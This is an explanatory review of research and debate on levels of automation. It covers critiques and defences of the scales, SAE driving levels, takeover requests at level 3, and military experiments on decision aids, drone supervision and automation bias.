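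Some of these effects would change the calculations a hospital makes before buying a pump. Bradshaw and colleagues cite the "law of stretched systems", under which organisations use any improvement to demand more or faster work. If a pump saves a nurse ten seconds on every dose, the hospital may give her more patients. The hospital then gains the time, and the nurse has less to spare when the pump fails. Automation meant to free people's attention and reduce the knowledge they need can also give them more to keep track of and new things to learn.

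The argument goes too far if it means that automating a task always creates new work for the operator. *To automate or not to automate*, which otherwise favors teaming, points out that engineers can automate some tasks with no overt effect on the operator, depending on the mental processing involved. A pump that keeps its flow steady as the bag empties probably saves the nurse a task without creating another.

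The four-stage model of 2000 did not depend on simple substitution either. A designer who follows its procedure already looks for some of the changes that Dekker and Woods describe, such as effects on people's skills.

### The defence of workload, awareness and trust

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who created the model, wrote in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008) that their critics had caricatured it as "abracadabra" and had made factual and conceptual errors in describing it.

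Most of their reply concerns another charge. Dekker, writing with Woods and later with Erik Hollnagel, had called situation awareness, workload and trust "folk models", meaning everyday ideas that lack a strong empirical foundation and that no experiment could prove wrong.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens responded by citing a large body of experiments. They argued that researchers can measure mental workload, situation awareness and trust through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own ratings, and can distinguish all three from performance. Situation awareness can also be checked against the facts. For example, a monitor can show whether a nurse is right to believe that a patient's blood pressure is steady.

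They added that a construct such as workload is not a statement of fact. Like temperature, it can't be true or false, but a claim about it can be. For example, several experiments have failed to confirm the claim that more automation lowers workload.

This is a good defence of the three constructs, but it doesn't show that levels are valid. Researchers could measure workload perfectly and find no difference between levels 5 and 6. The reply does raise a problem for Dekker and Woods. Anyone who wants to know whether a nurse and a pump "get along" must measure something, and the nurse's understanding, workload and trust are obvious candidates.

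### Designing for interdependence

The main alternative to levels starts from interdependence, the ways people and machines rely on each other to do a job. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues observed that earlier attempts at closer cooperation, including adaptive automation, still used levels of autonomy as their benchmark. In 2018 Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich proposed coactive design, a method that uses an analysis of interdependence to help decide what to automate.

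The analysis identifies what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other. Bradshaw and colleagues apply the first two requirements to both people and machines, since neither can coordinate with a partner without knowing its state and next move. David Woods calls machines that fail to signal these things "strong silent automation". The ability to direct matters most when something goes wrong and a person needs the machine to change what it is doing.

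The table applies these questions to two pumps used to treat falling blood pressure. Both announce a dose and start it after 60 seconds unless someone presses "stop", so both are at level 6 on the 1978 scale.

| | Pump A | Pump B |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse can observe | The drug and the dose | The drug, the dose and whether two pressure sensors agree |
| The nurse can predict | When this dose will start | When this dose will start, and what reading would trigger the next |
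| The nurse can direct | Stop the dose | Stop it, postpone it or cap later doses |
| The pump can detect | Whether someone has pressed "stop" | Also whether anyone has acknowledged the countdown |
| The pump can predict | Nothing about the nurse's work | When she is due to give another drug |
| The pump can request | Attention, with one alarm for everything | A particular check, such as "look at the sensor" |

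Suppose a sensor comes loose and reports a very low pressure. The nurse beside pump A sees a dose that would be reasonable if the reading were correct, and has a minute to discover that it isn't. The nurse beside pump B sees that the sensors disagree, so she postpones the dose and checks them. If no nurse is nearby, either pump delivers the drug.

The hospital can therefore learn from the level what happens if nobody responds, which is important, but not whether a nurse who does respond will have good reason to press the button. A defender of levels could answer that they are only for comparing systems that are otherwise equal, but two manufacturers' pumps rarely are.

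The table doesn't show how much each row matters, and pump B's extra information takes time to read. Some jobs also allow little interdependence between people and machines. For example, NASA built its Remote Agent software to direct distant spacecraft because instructions from Earth would have taken too long to arrive.

### Human control as a separate dimension

Shneiderman makes a more basic objection, to putting human control and automation at opposite ends of a single line. He argues that designers who use such a line conclude that they must give up some of one to get more of the other. He includes his own textbook among those that repeated the idea. His alternative has two axes, one for human control and one for automation, so a design can be high on both.

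| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | A surgical robot that helps a surgeon make finer cuts |
| Low human control | Mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers |

Shneiderman recommends high control with high automation for complex, poorly understood tasks, though not for everything. An airbag, for example, has to deploy before a person could approve it. He also warns against too much human control, which can be limited by safeguards such as an interlock that prevents pilots from reversing the engines' thrust until the landing gear detects the ground.

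Shneiderman is right that whole systems can avoid the trade-off between automation and human control. A surgeon, for example, may control an instrument more precisely because software steadies it. The trade-off is harder to avoid for a single decision. A pump either waits for a nurse's approval before giving a dose or it doesn't, and moving from level 5 to level 6 removes the need for her approval. Shneiderman's proposal works because "control" covers much more than approval, including setting the goal, limiting the doses and correcting the machine as it works.

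That breadth also makes the new axis hard to measure. A pump that needs the nurse's approval but offers only one drug gives her a different kind of control from a pump that doses freely within limits she sets, and the chart doesn't show which gives her more. Levels of control therefore raise the same question of construct validity as levels of automation.

The critics also disagree with one another. Bradshaw and colleagues want machines that are capable of teamwork, while Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates and should simply support people. Their diagrams also conflict over highly capable machines under close human control. Shneiderman might consider such a machine ideal, but Bradshaw and colleagues would call it under-reliance if the control keeps the machine from using its abilities. A designer who stops using levels still has to choose between these views.

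### Have the alternatives predicted performance?

Critics of levels demand evidence that a system's position on the scale predicts how people will perform, and their own proposals need the same evidence. Jamieson and Skraaning, who would consider discarding levels altogether, also warn against replacing them with "nuevo-folk models" that explain everything with a single idea such as teamwork or trust. They think either idea probably helps predict what happens when people work with automation, but that a designer who relies on only one will overlook other options.

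The case for teaming includes few predictions that an experiment could test. Dekker and Woods offer a question that is useful for starting a design but doesn't predict how fast a crew will recover. Bradshaw and colleagues contrast the hoped-for benefits of automation with the difficulties encountered in practice. These contrasts give good reason to expect side effects, but they don't show that a team designed around interdependence would suffer fewer.

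*Teaming With Technology*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found benefits from adaptive automation. Johnson and colleagues criticise that approach, among others, for depending on levels, so even this meta-analysis is hard to use as evidence for abandoning them.

Engineers have nevertheless taken up some of these methods. Kovesdi (2023), in *A Review of Sociotechnical Approaches for Nuclear Power Plant Modernization*, recommends that American plants examine how people and automation depend on each other before installing new digital systems. The review includes the decision ladder, a diagram that traces the flow of information to a decision. Engineers had already used it in a safety-related upgrade to set the standards that operators' manual actions had to meet. The wider framework had yet to be demonstrated with industry. The upgrade is evidence that the tools are usable, but it doesn't show that crews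 perform better with the resulting systems.

A recent US Army experiment comes much closer to a test. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 Army aviators carry out several computer tasks at once, with automation that could take over work based on a model of their workload. Each aviator completed four sessions, which combined two kinds of display with two kinds of handoff. The display was either transparent, showing the automation's state and the reasons for its actions, or opaque, without that information. The handoff was either voluntary, with the aviator choosing whether the automation took over, or forced, with no choice.

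An advocate of teaming would probably expect transparency and choice both to help. Only choice did.

| Outcome | Transparent rather than opaque display | Voluntary rather than forced handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Higher (p = .002) | Effect depended on the display (p = .006) |
| Situation awareness | Poorer understanding and anticipation (p = .005) | Better understanding across handoffs (p < .001) |
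| Trust | No significant change (p = .098) | Reliance better matched to the automation (p = .002) |

The best combination was an opaque display with voluntary handoffs, and the worst was a transparent display with forced ones. Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays as the default, with explanations available on request or in selected phases of a flight.

This result weakens the case for choosing pump B because its screen shows more, and it raises the same concern about Mumaw's proposal for more informative cockpit displays. Each new item may be worth knowing, but reading it takes attention away from the patient or the flight.

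Advocates of interdependence can reply that they ask for the right signals, which may be few, and that a cluttered display is bad design. They may well be right. But if they attribute every failure of transparency to the wrong choice of signals, their approach predicts as little as a routine-failure trade-off that can explain away every null result. To make a testable prediction, they would have to name the right signals before the experiment.

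The benefit of voluntary handoffs doesn't clearly favour teaming over levels, either. Automation that waits for consent resembles level 5 on the 1978 scale, and automation that takes over regardless and displays what it is doing resembles level 7. Someone who accepts levels might therefore have predicted that people would understand the situation better when they gave consent. The scale would have been less help in predicting the effect of the displays. Telling people less counts as more automation on the scale, which under the trade-off should have worsened their awareness, but here telling them less improved it.

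The aviators were professionals, but they did a battery of computer tasks instead of flying an aircraft, so the result may not carry over to a cockpit. The experiment also concerned the transfer of work between people and automation. A display that is a nuisance during an ordinary handoff might be what a crew needs when a sensor fails, and pilots facing something like MCAS would have had far more use for an explanation.

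A direct test of the two approaches would need designs that differ both in level and in what people can observe, predict and direct. Before the experiment, one group of analysts would rank the designs by level and forecast how well people would recover from a failure. Another group would make the same forecasts from interdependence tables. Designers would have more reason to use the approach that gave the more accurate forecasts. If the tables did no better than the levels, the considerable extra work of making them would not be justified.

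Jamieson and Skraaning argue that critics need not offer something better in order to reject levels. They are right as far as evidence goes, since the lack of an alternative doesn't make levels a valid measure, but designers still have to make choices in the meantime. When they worked on plans for highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and Skraaning needed to know whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that represented them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should handle those exchanges. They found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels. To fill in an interdependence table, a designer would at least have to write down who needs to know what, but only trials with crews could show which arrangement works better.

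## Have designers and regulators found levels useful?

A scale of automation can be useful even if its predictions fail. For example, a hospital can use one to see that "confirm" and "stop" buttons are separate options. A scale is useful if people who have it choose better designs, or misunderstand each other less, than people who don't. Most of the evidence comes from reports by designers, airlines and regulators who have tried using levels.

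In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue on the dispute. David Kaber wrote the opening paper, and other researchers replied, including Sheridan, Wickens and Endsley.

### Kaber's defence and the replies

Kaber accepted that individual experiments conflict, and that models based on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators of complex systems do. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he wanted to keep levels anyway because they are handy and because they are the best thing human-factors researchers have to offer designers, so nobody should discard them before a replacement exists.

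Kaber's remedy was to describe in more detail how people respond to each level, covering their performance, workload and situation awareness both in normal operation and when something goes wrong. He worked through an example using the levels of driving automation. With a complete table of these responses, a designer could look up a proposed level and see how people had coped with it before.

Filling in the table would be a huge job. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* (Ruscio, Metge and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme from Airbus Defence and Space with four stages and six levels at each stage. That allows 1,296 profiles, and testing each on 20 people would take almost 26,000 volunteers. Researchers could test the stages separately and add up the effects, but they would have to assume that automating the diagnosis doesn't change the effect of automating the treatment.

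In his reply, Wickens proposed both simplifying and elaborating the degree-of-automation model. A simpler model is easier to use but leaves out more, while a more elaborate one needs more of the data that researchers lack.

Endsley kept levels but gave them a smaller role. In *From Here to Autonomy*, she had described in 2017 an "automation conundrum", a version of the routine-failure trade-off in which making automation more reliable also leaves people less ready to take over. Her model of human oversight covers trust, monitoring and display design, among other things. *Situation awareness and the future of automation* lists the level of autonomy as one design choice among several. A designer using her model could respond to a worrying level by improving the display without changing the level.

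Sheridan, who had helped create the 1978 scale, was more sceptical than either. He argued that a science of function allocation may be unachievable. In a passage quoted by EE World, a trade publication, he expected the design of large systems to remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error". He also said he had never meant levels to prescribe how automation should be designed. That claim fits the 1978 report better than the four-stage model of 2000, which he and his co-authors offered as a guide to design.

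Sheridan had long been asking the question. *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998) summarises a debate he chaired on the motion that allocating functions "can never be done on a rational basis". David Woods spoke against the motion, though he later attacked the whole tradition of dividing tasks between people and machines. A person can reject levels and still think designers can reason about who should do what.

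The two sides agree more than their language suggests. In 2019 Kaber described which methods he would use at each phase of a project. He would start with levels, to list the feasible ways of dividing the work and roughly project the results, and use more detailed levels during detailed design. He would test prototypes with other methods, including interdependence analysis. Once the system was in use, he would use the performance data to revise his descriptions of the levels. Jamieson and Skraaning write that designers who apply levels may find that the idea doesn't survive beyond conceptual design. Both sides therefore expect levels to matter most at the beginning, but they disagree about whether a projection made at that point is useful.

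### Does a failed idea need a successor?

Jamieson and Skraaning reject Kaber's demand for a replacement. They borrow Jordan's 1963 argument about function allocation, that when researchers make no progress despite years of hard work, the likely cause is a faulty concept, and collecting more facts won't help. They also support their case with Kaber's own statement that if researchers can't connect observed performance to the theoretical descriptions of levels, those descriptions "have little import in terms of systems design".

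This is a good answer if levels are treated as a theory. A forecast that fails doesn't become more accurate because nobody has a better one, and a bad forecast can be worse than none. For example, a hospital choosing between two pumps may buy one without a trial if it trusts a forecast based on levels. If it knows it has no forecast, it has a reason to test both.

Kaber's argument is stronger for levels as an aid to thinking. A team that uses a scale only to list its options would lose something by giving it up, and a wrong prediction about situation awareness wouldn't affect the list. But the team could keep the list and drop the numbers, since it doesn't need to know that "confirm" is a 5 and "stop" a 6. Mary Cummings came close to this position in her own reply. According to Kaber's summary, she thought levels were useful in design only for classifying systems.

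### Cockpits and drilling rigs

A US working group on flight deck automation reported in 2013 that several airlines had begun with a policy that defined levels of automation as a simple hierarchy. After using it in training and operations, several of them concluded that no such hierarchy existed and rewrote their policies so that pilots could use whatever combination of features suited the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning quote the report as evidence against levels.

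The trouble is that pilots can select automated features separately. A flight director shows the pilot how to steer, an autopilot does the steering, an autothrottle sets the thrust, and a flight management system works out the route. If each were simply on or off, there would be 16 combinations. An airline that set the level by counting how many were on would give six different pairs the same level. A pilot steering by hand with automatic thrust has a different job from one who sets the thrust while the autopilot steers, and a crew told to "go down one level" wouldn't know which feature to switch off.

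This is good evidence about operating rules, because the airlines had good reason to want a simple policy that worked. It doesn't show that crews flew more safely after the change. It also counts only against a single ranking of the whole cockpit, so an airline could still rank two versions of its autopilot.

Aircraft regulators avoid the problem by looking at functions one at a time. Kaliardos (2022), in *Enough Fluff*, describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration, where he works, approves a new design. Specialists may analyse hundreds of functions, including how the manufacturer has implemented each one and what it assumes about the crew. They don't use categories of automation, which would hide the detail they need.

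The same agency does use categories in its plan for future urban air travel, which places the human "within", "on" or "over" the loop. Kaliardos accepts that they convey a general progression but finds the boundaries unclear. A person "on the loop" supervises the automation and can take full control, which is roughly what airline pilots already do. A person "over the loop" waits for the automation to signal that help is needed. Cockpit alerts already work that way, so an inspector could place a present-day airliner in either category.

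At a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in 2014, Clinton Chapman, a chief software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, said that a technical group on drilling automation had been reviewing the 1978 scale and Endsley and Kaber's levels over its previous five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone in the audience found the idea useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson, who was there, asked for confirmation, Chapman replied that the group considered levels an abstraction that was not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

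The silence of one group of engineers is limited evidence, and the story comes from a critic of levels. But these engineers had spent several meetings on the idea and had no stake in the academic dispute, so their verdict deserves some weight. Their verdict was only about design, and levels might still help drillers explain their systems to outsiders.

Other engineers still use levels. Ruscio and colleagues cite the critics' arguments but reply that somebody still has to write down what the person and the machine each do before designing a screen. They also value a common vocabulary for the many professions on a project. Their example is a tool that helps air traffic controllers put arriving aircraft in order. It scores 3 out of 5 for gathering information, 5 for analysing it, 2 for choosing an action and 0 for carrying it out, because the controller still instructs the pilots.

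That profile avoids the airlines' problem because nobody has to combine the four values into one. The Airbus team found that even experts can struggle to tell neighbouring levels apart, so it also wrote a decision tree to help engineers assign them. The scheme is evidence that a working design team wants levels, but the team had not yet validated it. One of the team's aims was to improve the scheme's forecasts of performance.

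### The driving levels

The car industry has adopted levels more widely than any of these. SAE International issued its standard in January 2014. The April 2021 revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, has six levels.

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or steps in briefly | Drive |
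| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls the speed | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls the speed | Watch the road and step in when necessary |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does all the driving under certain conditions | Take over when asked |
| 4 | High driving automation | Does all the driving under certain conditions and copes with its own failures | Nothing while the system is on |
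| 5 | Full driving automation | Does the same wherever a person could drive | Nothing while the system is on |

The standard avoids some of the older scales' faults. It assigns a level to the feature that is switched on, so one car can be at level 2 on a motorway and level 4 in a car park. Its table also specifies who is supposed to be driving, which matters to courts and insurers.

SAE defines what each person is supposed to do by the design of the system, regardless of what people do in practice. A driver who stops watching the road at level 1 is still the driver. Manufacturers assign the level according to what they intended, and nobody measures it. A level is therefore easy to state but nearly worthless for predicting whether the driver will be paying attention.

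A level also isn't a safety rating. SAE's standard leaves out automatic emergency braking because it acts only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's job. Two cars can therefore both be at level 0 even if only one of them brakes automatically for a child in the road. Jamieson and Skraaning ask how well a scheme with such gaps can serve regulators. The exclusion makes sense if the levels are meant to describe who is driving, but a buyer who reads them as safety ratings will be misled.

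SAE's six levels compress 24 functions that a person or a machine might perform, by Kaliardos's count. He starts with steering, speed control and responding to events, each in normal and fallback operation, then adds the question of whether conditions are suitable and distinguishes deciding from acting. He thinks the six levels may be good enough for description, which is all SAE says they are for, but he notes that the standard needs many explanations to make them work.

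Governments have used the levels to regulate as well as to describe. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, object that the US road safety regulator adopted them as its standard categories, and that level 2 was the highest many states allowed at the time without formal regulation. That limit matters to manufacturers, which assign the level themselves.

At level 2 the software steers and controls the speed, leaving the driver mostly to watch for situations it can't handle. People do this badly, as Fitts warned in 1951. Canellas and Haga begin with the case of Walter Huang, who died in 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier. Tesla said the crash could have happened only because he was not paying attention. Canellas and Haga reply that designers could have foreseen such inattention, so drivers can't bear all the blame.

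They make a strong case against the design of level 2 systems but a weaker one against the levels themselves, because carmakers could have sold the same systems without any numbering. Still, the levels may have made an unreasonable job look like an accepted category. Kaber also worries that if software takes over the easy hazards, drivers will get less practice and may become less able to handle moderate ones before engineers have automated those too.

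The levels have not given everyone a common language either. Auto Innovators (2022), a group of carmakers, wrote to SAE about "persistent confusion" among consumers and policymakers over the difference between level 2 and levels 3 to 5, and especially over what the driver must do. The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is the most important in the table. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, a paper from MIT, proposes telling consumers only whether they are "driving" or "riding". This would be easier to remember, although level 3 fits neither word very well.

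### The driver who does not respond

At level 3 the driver may stop watching the road but must take over when the car signals. Toshiyuki Inagaki's Japanese lecture slides, *何のための自動運転？ 誰のための自動運転？* (2018), show how little time that can leave. With ten seconds' warning at 120 kilometres an hour, the car travels 333 metres while the driver puts down a book, looks up and works out what is going on.

Some drivers will fail to take control when the system requests it, and Inagaki and Sheridan (2018) asked what happens then in *A Critique of the SAE Conditional Driving Automation Definition*. The 2016 version of the SAE standard assumed that the system would switch itself off an appropriate time after the request. If the driver had not responded by then, nobody would be controlling the car.

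To find alternatives, they went back to the ten-level scale and treated the handover as the action that needs approval. At level 5, the system hands over only once it has confirmed that the driver has taken control, and otherwise tries to bring the car to a safe stop. At level 6, it hands over when the time runs out unless the driver refuses, in which case it tries to stop safely. If the driver is asleep and doesn't respond, the system still hands over, leaving nobody in control of the car.

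They compared the designs by expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 10 points, a car that stops itself is worth 8, and an uncontrolled car is worth −100. Suppose also that 90% of drivers take over in time, and that 4% refuse if they have the option.

| Design | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Switches off when the time runs out | 0.90 × 10 − 0.10 × 100 | −1.0 |
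| Switches off unless the driver refuses | 0.90 × 10 + 0.04 × 8 − 0.06 × 100 | 3.3 |
| Keeps control until the driver takes over | 0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × 8 | 9.8 |

The points are invented, but Inagaki and Sheridan proved that the order holds generally under their assumptions. They assumed that a car heading for a safe stop is better than a car nobody controls, and that drivers respond equally often to all three requests.

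The assumption about drivers is open to doubt, because people may hurry less if they know the car will cope. Slower responses would not change the result with the points above, since the third design would still score 8 if nobody ever responded. They could change it if the car can only stop in a traffic lane. If such a stop is worth −50 and 90% of drivers take over in the first design, the third design does worse than the first when fewer than about 82% of its drivers take over.

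Inagaki and Sheridan concluded that the best design fit none of the 2016 levels. It wasn't level 3, because the car dealt with the driver's failure to respond. They argued that it wasn't level 4 either, because a level 4 system must work without relying on anyone to respond. The 2014 version had included such a design under the name "high automation", and they recommended restoring that level or rewriting level 3 to include the design. Even if a car can always stop itself safely, and so has all the ability level 4 requires, it matters whether the driver is expected to respond, because she needs to know whether it is safe to go to sleep.

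Kaber objected to level 3 for a different reason. He thought drivers should do more at that level, including some of the navigation and monitoring. This might keep them readier to take over, but they would give up the free time that makes level 3 attractive.

The critique also shows that levels can be useful without forecasting anything. Sheridan, who doubted that function allocation could be a science, used his old scale to list designs that the driving levels had left out. The calculation and its assumptions determined how those designs ranked. Inagaki's slides end by suggesting that "modes" might have been a better word than "levels" for driving automation, since a higher number doesn't mean a better system.

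### What regulators have done with level 3

SAE has responded to the confusion by revising its definitions. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists a clearer distinction between levels 3 and 4 first among the 2021 changes. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, notes that the changes cover the role of the person who must be ready to take over. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) presents the standard's repeated revisions as a way for the industry to learn. That is a fair defence of a shared vocabulary, but because the definitions change, a law or contract that cites "level 3" should also specify the edition.

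China went further with its own classification, which was due to take effect in March 2022. The Chinese outlet 天天值得买 (2026) republished an article written before that date, *自动驾驶国内新标准即将实施,对比国外标准有何不同?*. The classification also has levels 0 to 5, but if the user of a level 3 system doesn't respond to a request, the system must itself reduce the risk to an acceptable level. This requirement, which the 2016 SAE definition lacked, is close to what Inagaki and Sheridan had recommended. According to the article, the standard calls for "appropriate" measures to reduce risk but doesn't define them.

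In August 2026 China added a mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 systems, which will take effect on July 1, 2027, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Manufacturers will have to test their systems in simulation, on test sites and on roads, and level 3 vehicles must be able to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. The levels determine which vehicles the standard covers and which must monitor the driver, while separate requirements deal with safety. Classifying vehicles in this way is a much less demanding use of levels than predicting how drivers will behave.

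The monitoring rule faces a difficulty that Inagaki had raised in 2018. At level 2 a camera can check whether the driver's eyes are on the road, but at level 3 the driver may look away, so the monitoring system has to predict whether someone reading a book could be driving safely ten seconds from now. If not, the car can request a takeover anyway and risk getting no response, request one while being prepared to stop by itself, or skip the request and handle the problem alone, as a level 4 car would.

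## What happens when levels are varied in military tasks?

Unlike a car that alerts its driver to take over, targeting software may give no warning when it fails, because a wrong recommendation can look exactly like a right one. The experiments closest to military use are therefore more informative about whether people catch a machine's errors than about how well they work by hand after it breaks down. There are few such experiments, and most participants were not doing their own jobs.

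### Advice about targets

Crocoll and Coury (1990) had people identify and engage targets in an air-defence task. Imperfect software gave them either a target's status or a recommendation about what the target was. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) report in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* that the software's errors did more harm when it gave recommendations.

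The same paper describes a more realistic experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007). Students looked at a map of a simulated battlefield that showed enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. They had to pick out the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. The experiment compared four aids.

| Aid | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Information | Possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with details such as the distance between them |
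| Low decision support | All the pairings, in order of priority |
| Medium decision support | The three best pairings |
| High decision support | The single best pairing |

The decision aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time. When the advice was right, all the aids made students more accurate. The decision aids helped more than the information aid, and the benefit grew with the level of decision support. Reliable decision aids also helped students choose faster. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three decision aids but not with the information aid.

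That loss is missing from the 2014 meta-analysis of the routine-failure trade-off. The team scored this experiment for routine performance, side tasks and workload, but not for situation awareness, where the loss would have counted. They gave the icing experiment no score for situation awareness either. Their averages therefore leave out some of the best evidence of a drawback to automation.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that designers can automate the gathering and analysis of information to a very high level, but should keep decision support at a moderate level when the stakes are high. The experiment supports the advice about information better than the advice about decisions. Even a ranked list of every option, which is a moderate level of decision support, misled students. The paper's explanation also counts against a moderate level. Students with the information aid still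 had to work out how good each option was, while any ranking did that for them.

The paper describes THAAD, a US Army defence against ballistic missiles that is already in use, as having fairly high automation for gathering information, analysing it and selecting a decision, with a person in control of carrying it out. If soldiers behave like these students, the person at the last step will sometimes approve a wrong choice made earlier.

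Wrong advice did more damage when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time, probably because people check a more reliable aid less. The more reliable aid can still lead to fewer errors overall, because it gives wrong advice less often. Suppose people follow 70% of the wrong advice from the more reliable aid and 40% from the less reliable one. In 100 decisions, they would follow 14 of the more reliable aid's 20 wrong answers and 16 of the other's 40.

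### Four drones and twelve operators

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2007), 12 participants (students, officer cadets and active-duty personnel) each supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. They had to hit each target within a set time but could ask for a delay, which they were more likely to get if they asked early. Everyone completed one session with seven unexpected events and another with 13. Three people used each version of the software.

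| Version | Level on the 1978 scale | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | Showed the schedule as a table of text |
| Passive | 2 | Showed the schedule as a coloured timeline |
| Active | 4 | Added warnings of busy periods and suggested changes to relieve them |
| Super-active | 6 | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds |

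In the quieter session, the versions made no detectable difference. In the busier one, people with the active version did worst. They fixated on possible clashes later in the mission and tried to perfect the whole schedule, repeatedly asking for delays while urgent work accumulated. The software's predictions for the next five minutes were much more reliable than those for 10 or 15 minutes ahead, but under pressure people treated them all as equally likely. Each suggestion also dealt with only one clash, so accepting it could cause another.

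Jamieson and Skraaning list the experiment among those that found no effect in complex work, and the overall difference between versions was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = .076). They describe the participants as active-duty military personnel, but the group also included students and cadets.

Endsley replies that three people per version is very few, and that high automation in the form of veto control still tended to make performance worse. She is right about the sample, but veto control was not the version that did badly. In a direct comparison for the busier session, people with veto control scored significantly higher than people with the active version (p = .032), according to a longer report on the same experiment, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. The trend Endsley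 cites is real, but performance did not steadily worsen as automation increased.

The four versions don't form a clear order. Manual and passive differ mainly in how they display the schedule. The active version (level 4) gives advice about scheduling, while the super-active version (level 6) drops that advice and automates the firing instead. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that this particular scheduling advice was harmful, but poor evidence for or against any claim about levels.

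### Strikes on cancelled targets

The same experiment tested more directly whether people catch errors. Sometimes a message cancelled a target, and the operator had to make sure that no drone attacked it. Participants struck eight cancelled targets in all, seven of them in the busier session.

People with veto control struck more cancelled targets than people with the passive or active versions, and Cummings and Mitchell suspect they had stopped checking the computer's actions against the latest orders. This would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's choice without looking for evidence against it. However, people with the manual version also made more of these errors, even though they fired the weapons themselves. The differences between versions were far from statistically significant (p = .878). Eight errors among 12 people are too few to show whether veto control makes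 such strikes more likely, though they do suggest that a heavy workload makes them more likely.

The awareness results are even harder to use because it is unclear which measure produced them. People with veto control seemed to understand the current situation best. Cummings and Mitchell say the scores came from questions that participants answered in a chat window. But Mitchell and colleagues report the same p-values for observers' ratings, and say they dropped the chat questions because the two measures disagreed.

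If the scores are observers' ratings, they are biased towards veto control for a reason unrelated to the operator's awareness. One rating depended on how long drones waited at targets because the operator had lost track of them. Under veto control, the computer fired without waiting for a command, so a drone was less likely to be left circling even if the operator had noticed nothing.

### Routing drones

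In Calhoun, Draper and Ruff (2009), six military personnel who were not specialists in the task planned routes for simulated drones at three levels of automation. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the study as a first check that the simulation worked and say that participants supervised either one drone or three. People took longest at the high level of automation because they spent time verifying the aid's imperfect suggestions.

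Critics count this result as evidence against the trade-off, and the experiment has a negative routine score in the 2014 meta-analysis. Endsley counts it as evidence for the trade-off, as a sign that high automation slows people down when it is unreliable. She notes that the trend was not significant (p = .16) and that the original researchers attributed this to the small sample. A negative score requires a significant difference, so the two sides must be relying on different tests.

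They also disagree about what kind of performance the experiment measured. The delay contradicts the prediction if working with an imperfect aid counts as routine, but fits it if that counts as a kind of failure. In either case, the usual explanation that people have stopped paying attention doesn't fit, since these six were slow because they were checking. The students in the targeting experiment instead decided faster with decision aids and made more errors when the advice was wrong. Slow decisions and errors are very different problems for a commander, who can't use a scale of automation to predict which one a crew will have.

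Later Air Force experiments suggest another reason why predictions based on a level of automation are unreliable. Participants first assigned tasks to drones and then replanned their routes, with either low or high automation for each step. They finished both steps faster when the two levels matched than when they differed. A follow-up with more work found the same advantage across several tasks, and Ruff and Calhoun attributed the difference to people losing track of which task the machine was doing.

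The effect of automating both jobs isn't the sum of the effects of automating each one, which is a problem for Kaber's table of responses. It also complicates the advice to combine high automation for information with moderate automation for decisions, since that also mixes levels. But the Air Force tested mixtures across two jobs, and the same difficulty may not arise when levels are mixed across the stages of one job.

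Another Air Force experiment shows that a comparison of levels can easily include a difference in how much time operators have. When operators switched from one drone's camera to another's, the view either jumped at once or appeared to fly out, pause high above the new drone and fly in. The pause lasted two seconds in the fully automatic version, while in the semi-automatic version the operator could look around and decide when to fly in. The results favoured giving the operator that control, but Ruff and Calhoun acknowledge that a longer automatic pause might have worked as well, so operators may have needed more time rather than less automation.

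Experiments on veto control have also produced conflicting results. Cummings and Mitchell describe two earlier studies by Ruff and colleagues in which people operated up to four drones. The studies compared manual control, software that waited for consent, and software that acted unless vetoed. In the first study, people performed best and were most aware of the situation when the software waited for consent. In the second, the level of automation made no difference.

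### Rare threats and tired operators

Automation errors may be much rarer in military work than in these experiments. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* concerns people who search sonar data from unmanned vehicles for threats on the ocean floor and may inspect an entire data set without finding one. Suppose one image in 500 contains a threat and the software that marks suspicious objects misses one threat in ten. An operator would then come across a missed threat about once in 5,000 images, while students in the targeting experiment got wrong advice on at least one in five decisions.

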